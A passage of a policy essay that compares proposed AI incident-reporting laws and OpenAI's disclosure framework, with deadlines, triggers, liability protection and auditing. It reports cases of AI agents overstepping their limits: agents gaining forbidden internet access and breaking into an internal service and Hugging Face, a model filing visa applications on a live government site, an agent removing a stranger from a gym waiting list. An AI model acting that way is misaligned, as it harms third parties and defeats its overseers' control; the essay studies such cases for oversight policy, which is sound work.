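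This is an improvement for simple cases. OpenAI took 114 days to publish the case of the exposed access key. Counted from the case's discovery on 25 May, the six-day target would have fallen on 2 June and the 12-day target on 10 June.

OpenAI has acknowledged that the Hugging Face intrusion would have gone on the track with no timetable, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026). That track is for complex cases, particularly those involving other organisations, so the cases outsiders most need to hear about have no deadline. These cases take the longest to investigate, but a short first notice does not require a finished investigation, and OpenAI already accepts that it may publish a case before it has fixed the behaviour.

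The framework has been in use since September. OpenAI plans to develop more objective criteria with other developers and regulators, and is working on ways to report incidents to the US government, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*.

The White House has started asking for such reports. In October, Anthropic disclosed that a model it was testing had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications on a live State Department website after a practice version of the form failed to load. The White House's new Super Intelligence Force responded that developers must disclose incidents immediately (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*). It then put Emil Michael, a senior defence official, in charge of designing a process. Immediate disclosure is stricter than any deadline in the bills, but the demand is of little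 use until somebody defines an incident and Congress makes the duty enforceable.

### The proposals compared

| Proposal | Trigger | Time allowed | Recipient | If severity is unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Weight theft, loss of control, dangerous deception, catastrophic harm | 72 hours from reasonable belief | Commerce Department, and state attorneys general who opt in | Developer may amend its report |
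| AI Incident Reporting Act | Listed behaviour, thefts, capabilities and near misses | 7 days from knowledge or reasonable belief | Commerce Department, which informs congressional leaders | Incomplete first report, then compulsory supplements |
| California's recommendations | SB 53's list, extended to loss of control | 48 hours | State agencies | Depends on the eventual bill |
| OpenAI's framework | Misaligned behaviour that senior staff decide to disclose | 6 or 12 business days, or no deadline | The public | Slower track |

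The bills and the California recommendations would probably all have required a report on the Hugging Face intrusion. The due date would depend on which of OpenAI's discoveries starts the reporting period. The California column shows the deadline if the 48 hours run from the event in each row.

| What OpenAI knew | FRONTIER Act | AI Incident Reporting Act | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents had forbidden internet access (about 26 May) | 29 May | 2 June | 28 May |
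| Someone had broken into an internal service at administrator level (5 July) | 8 July | 12 July | 7 July |
| Its agents were probably behind the Hugging Face break-in (20 July) | 23 July | 27 July | 22 July |

Under the FRONTIER Act, 8 July is the most defensible date for a report. By 5 July, responders had traced earlier trouble on the network to the agents and found that the software service the agents used was compromised, which is good evidence of a loss of control. A report on 8 July would have come three days before the agents first took secrets from Hugging Face. But OpenAI treated the event as a flaw in one piece of software and would probably have argued for 23 July, two days after its public announcement. OpenAI could have made the same argument under California's version.

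The AI Incident Reporting Act would probably have required a report by 2 June. Its trigger is an attempt to get around safeguards or gain unauthorised access, so nobody would have had to decide whether the agents were out of control. The bill exempts behaviour that comes solely from an evaluation designed to elicit it, but the agents that got online in May were in training. For the July events, OpenAI could have argued that a hacking test is meant to elicit unauthorised access. The word "solely" weakens that argument, because the test did not call for an attack on OpenAI's own infrastructure.

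None of the proposals deals well with attacks that people direct. The espionage campaign that used Claude is an example. Assuming Anthropic understood the campaign on 15 September 2025, the FRONTIER Act would have required no report, because Anthropic kept control of its model and the known damage was far below the catastrophic threshold. California's recommendations and a framework like OpenAI's concern models that misbehave, so they probably would not have covered the campaign either.

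The campaign was strong evidence that Claude could speed up serious cyberattacks, so the AI Incident Reporting Act would have required a report by 22 September, 52 days before Anthropic published its account. But this trigger depends on the model's capability, not on the attack itself. If Anthropic had already told the Commerce Department what Claude could do, it might have argued that the campaign revealed nothing new.

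The FRONTIER Act improves on SB 53 for the worst AI-enabled attacks. Its definition of catastrophic risk includes non-public help with a "cyber weapon", whether or not people supervise the model. If a gang used a hosted model to build one and the attack killed 60 hospital patients, the developer would probably have to report within 72 hours of connecting its model to the deaths. The bill doesn't define "cyber weapon", so a developer could still dispute whether ordinary attack code qualifies.

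Most of these proposals would still not cover attacks with open-weight models, because the model's developer cannot see the attacks. In *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, Matias and Zhang (2026) find a University of Toronto demonstration more worrying than the Hugging Face intrusion. The researchers showed that publicly available models running on local machines could power a worm that adapts its strategy as it spreads. Only victims could report such a worm, so CISA's rule is more relevant to it than any of these proposals.

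### Too many reports, and the cost of sorting them

Developers do not reject reporting in principle. *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, a brief from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, calls for timely notification of "actionable information" to those who need it. The argument for a high threshold is that most early information is not actionable, and that an office that receives thousands of trivial reports will miss the few that matter.

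The Loss of Control Observatory, a project with funding from the UK's AI Security Institute, collects posts on X about AI systems that defy or deceive their users. Dalmacija Danas' *AI sve češće ignorira naredbe i zaobilazi zaštitu*, a Croatian news report, says the observatory counted more than 300 cases in July 2026, almost twice the June figure, and more than 1,600 over the year. In one case, an AI agent removed a stranger from an Australian gym's waiting list to get its user into a morning class, then apologised but could not put the person back. Because the agent did something its user had not asked for and could not undo it, a cautious lawyer might report the incident under a law that leaves "loss of control" undefined.

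Those are only the cases that users chose to post, and not all of them would involve a frontier model. Even so, they make a trigger based on "loss of control" alone look unwise. A trigger that named particular events, such as an agent entering another organisation's system without permission, would exclude most of these cases.

Supporters of lower thresholds also propose letting developers group minor cases in one monthly table and report individually only those that meet a higher test. Grouping brings back some of the delay, as OpenAI's former practice of saving up cases did. A monthly deadline would limit the wait, but someone would still have to decide which cases were minor when minor and severe ones look alike.

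A state could instead keep its threshold high and invite voluntary reports of any incident below it. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) draws on nine safety-critical industries to consider the roles of mandatory thresholds and voluntary channels. Voluntary reporting has a poor record for AI. Cal OES states that not all developers report consistently or sufficiently, and gives this as its reason for mandatory reporting.

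A related objection is that reporting takes up engineers' time, because those who can describe an intrusion are usually the people trying to stop it. Staged filing partly answers this, since a first report can be a few sentences long. But the AI Incident Reporting Act would also require a developer to search an enormous volume of training and testing records for signs that a model had tried to evade oversight. That search would take more work than writing the report, and staged filing would not shorten it. The best defence of this requirement is that developers should be looking for this behaviour anyway.

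### Early reports that prove wrong

A report that a company writes within 72 hours will often contain mistakes. Critics point out that a public mistake can frighten customers and move a share price, and that a correction seldom gets the same attention. The usual reply is that the first report should be confidential and the developer should be able to correct it. CISA's proposed rule, which lets a company withdraw its claim that an incident was serious, would be a good model.

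Reports under the two bills may not stay confidential. Every state attorney general could opt in to receive reports under the FRONTIER Act, and ten members of Congress would hear of urgent ones under the AI Incident Reporting Act. Any of them could leak a half-understood report.

A confidential channel also protects a listed developer less than a privately held one. If Anthropic told the Commerce Department about a theft of weights and judged the theft material, it would still have to file publicly within four business days of that judgement. The confidential report would be a dated record of what the company knew, which could embarrass it if it had taken a long time to decide the theft was material.

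### Legal exposure and help to attackers

A developer that searches its old logs may find evidence that hurts it in court, so its lawyers have a reason to discourage the search. A lower threshold with heavy penalties could strengthen that reason. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* acknowledges that fear of legal exposure makes developers reluctant to disclose, and suggests protecting them from liability that arises from taking part in a reporting scheme.

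Under the AI Incident Reporting Act, nobody could use a developer's report as evidence against the developer in a civil or criminal case, and no government could use the information to regulate the developer or take enforcement action. Officials could still use it to respond to a danger and to enforce the reporting duty. The FRONTIER Act's section on incident reports has no such protection. If the FRONTIER Act had been in force in July, California's attorney general could have opted in, received OpenAI's report and perhaps relied on it in his lawsuit.

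Broad protection also has problems. It covers the report but not the underlying facts, so a victim could still sue using evidence obtained independently. Lawyers would argue about whether evidence is independent if officials looked for it only because of the report. The ban on regulatory use also seems too wide, because an agency that learned from a report that a developer was running dangerous tests might be unable to cite that fact when imposing stricter conditions.

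Even perfect immunity would only make it less risky for a developer to find an incident, without giving it a reason to look. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* makes a more inventive proposal for voluntary schemes, in which developers pay money in advance and get it back gradually if they take part in good faith. Good faith would be hard to judge without seeing the logs. Zaheed Kara's brief for the research organisation GovAI, *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, recommends only pilot schemes for legal protection. That seems right, since nobody yet knows how much protection it would take to change developers' behaviour.

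The objection that disclosure helps attackers is strongest while a flaw remains unpatched, because a public account of how agents escaped from a test could help other intruders use the same route. Confidential reporting mostly solves this, but it also collects the weaknesses of every frontier developer in one government office, which would be a target for foreign intelligence services. The danger is realistic, since the hackers who broke into Microsoft in 2023 took its correspondence with federal agencies. A developer could leave the technical details out of its first report, but officials would then find it harder to connect one intrusion with another.

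### A duty to reassess

Lower thresholds would still miss incidents that staff examine, judge minor and close. A duty to reassess would require a developer to reopen a closed incident when it receives facts that could change that judgement. The reporting deadline would then run from when the developer receives those facts.

Parts of this idea are already in the bills. The AI Incident Reporting Act would require supplements, but only after a first report. The FRONTIER Act comes closer in its rules for independent verifiers, the licensed bodies that would assess the largest developers. If new information leads a verifier to determine that its earlier approval of a developer's risk controls is no longer valid, it would have to tell the government within seven days. The same would apply if a developer's earlier statement about its corrective measures has become inaccurate or misleading. These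 rules cover the quality of safety measures rather than individual incidents, but drafters could adapt them to incidents in a few lines.

Hugging Face would have gained little directly. On 16 July it announced that an unidentified AI system had broken in. OpenAI had recently dealt with misbehaviour by its own agents on its network, so the announcement should arguably have prompted its staff to recheck their records of it. A 72-hour period starting that day would have ended on 19 July, only a day before OpenAI made the connection without any such duty.

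An earlier review would have helped more. The break-in that responders found on 5 July was a good reason to reread the 27 June alert and the late May observations. A reviewer might then have told the incident's leaders about the agents' message board before testing restarted on 7 July. The main benefit of a duty to reassess may therefore be that it prompts people to reread earlier records, whether or not a report follows.

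The duty would need a list of facts that reopen a case. Obvious candidates are a complaint from a victim, stolen material on sale, and a second incident that used the same method. An AI developer could also run each new version of its monitor over all its closed incidents, as OpenAI did with the records of the July tests. This would be cheaper, since the expense would mostly be computing time.

A duty to reassess closed incidents would work only if the developer still had the logs. GovAI's brief recommends that regulators specify what data frontier developers must preserve. The developer would also need to keep a short note of why it closed each incident, so that a later reader could tell which new facts matter.

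The hardest part to write is the rule for when the 72-hour reporting period starts. Suppose a hospital emails a developer a piece of attack code on 1 June 2027. An engineer opens the message on 22 June and matches the code to the developer's model on 26 June. If the period runs from the match, the report is due on 29 June, and the developer has gained by leaving the message unread. If it runs from receipt, the report is due on 4 June, when the developer knows only that a hospital has complained, so every mistaken complaint would also produce a report.

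A workable compromise would set a short deadline for reviewing new information and start the reporting period when a competent reviewer would have formed a reasonable belief. That would stop developers from benefiting from delay, but a regulator would have to decide how quickly a competent reviewer would have formed that belief.

### Checking a claim of ignorance

The FRONTIER Act's deadline starts when a developer "learns facts", so a developer accused of reporting late will often reply that it did not know them. Nearly all the evidence of what it learned is in its own messages and logs.

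Victims and outside researchers can show what an agent did, but rarely what the developer's staff saw. Hugging Face found the name of an OpenAI server in its evidence but had no way to know about the warnings in May. Kara recommends more reliable ways to attribute agents to their developers. This would also help establish what a developer knew, because a victim that could identify the developer could notify it, and the developer could not then deny knowing about the intrusion after that date.

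Employees know more than outsiders do. According to The Next Web, Reuters reported that OpenAI's leaders had known about the German wiki for weeks and kept it hidden, which no outsider could have observed directly. California's recommendations would extend whistleblower protection to contractors and former employees, who may be freer to speak. But an employee may have seen only one alert or one meeting, and a regulator should not have to rely on someone risking a career.

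The FRONTIER Act's independent verifiers would be better placed, because they could see unredacted records, question staff and examine systems, and would report at least every six months. Only developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would need a verifier, and each would choose its own. Rif Saurous, who works at the evaluation nonprofit METR, told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies, CalMatters reports. California's expert panel suggests that state officials consider assigning evaluations themselves, which would remove much of that pressure.

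The bill also appears to have a drafting gap. It lets a verifier refer violations of the independent verification section to prosecutors, but the duty to report incidents is in a different section. A verifier that found an unreported theft could describe the theft in its assessment as a weakness, but would have no express power to refer the failure to report to prosecutors.

The AI Incident Reporting Act would let the Commerce Department inspect records and summon witnesses. Officials usually use such powers when they already suspect something, but the bill would also allow, though not require, them to pick closed incidents at random and read the logs. If a developer had wrongly closed 5% of its incidents, a random sample of 20 would have about a 64% chance of including at least one of those errors, and a sample of 60 would have about a 95% chance.

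Neither bill settles whether an alert from an AI monitor counts as the developer's knowledge. If an alert counts, a deadline could expire before anyone has read it, and developers would have a reason to run fewer monitors. If it doesn't, developers could delay the deadline by leaving alerts unread. Counting an alert as knowledge would be fairer if the law also required developers to run monitors and allowed a day or two for someone to read the results.

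Without a duty to monitor, a developer can truthfully claim ignorance even when it is at fault for not knowing. OpenAI did not run its reasoning monitor on the July tests, so an inspector reviewing every alert on file would have found none from that monitor.
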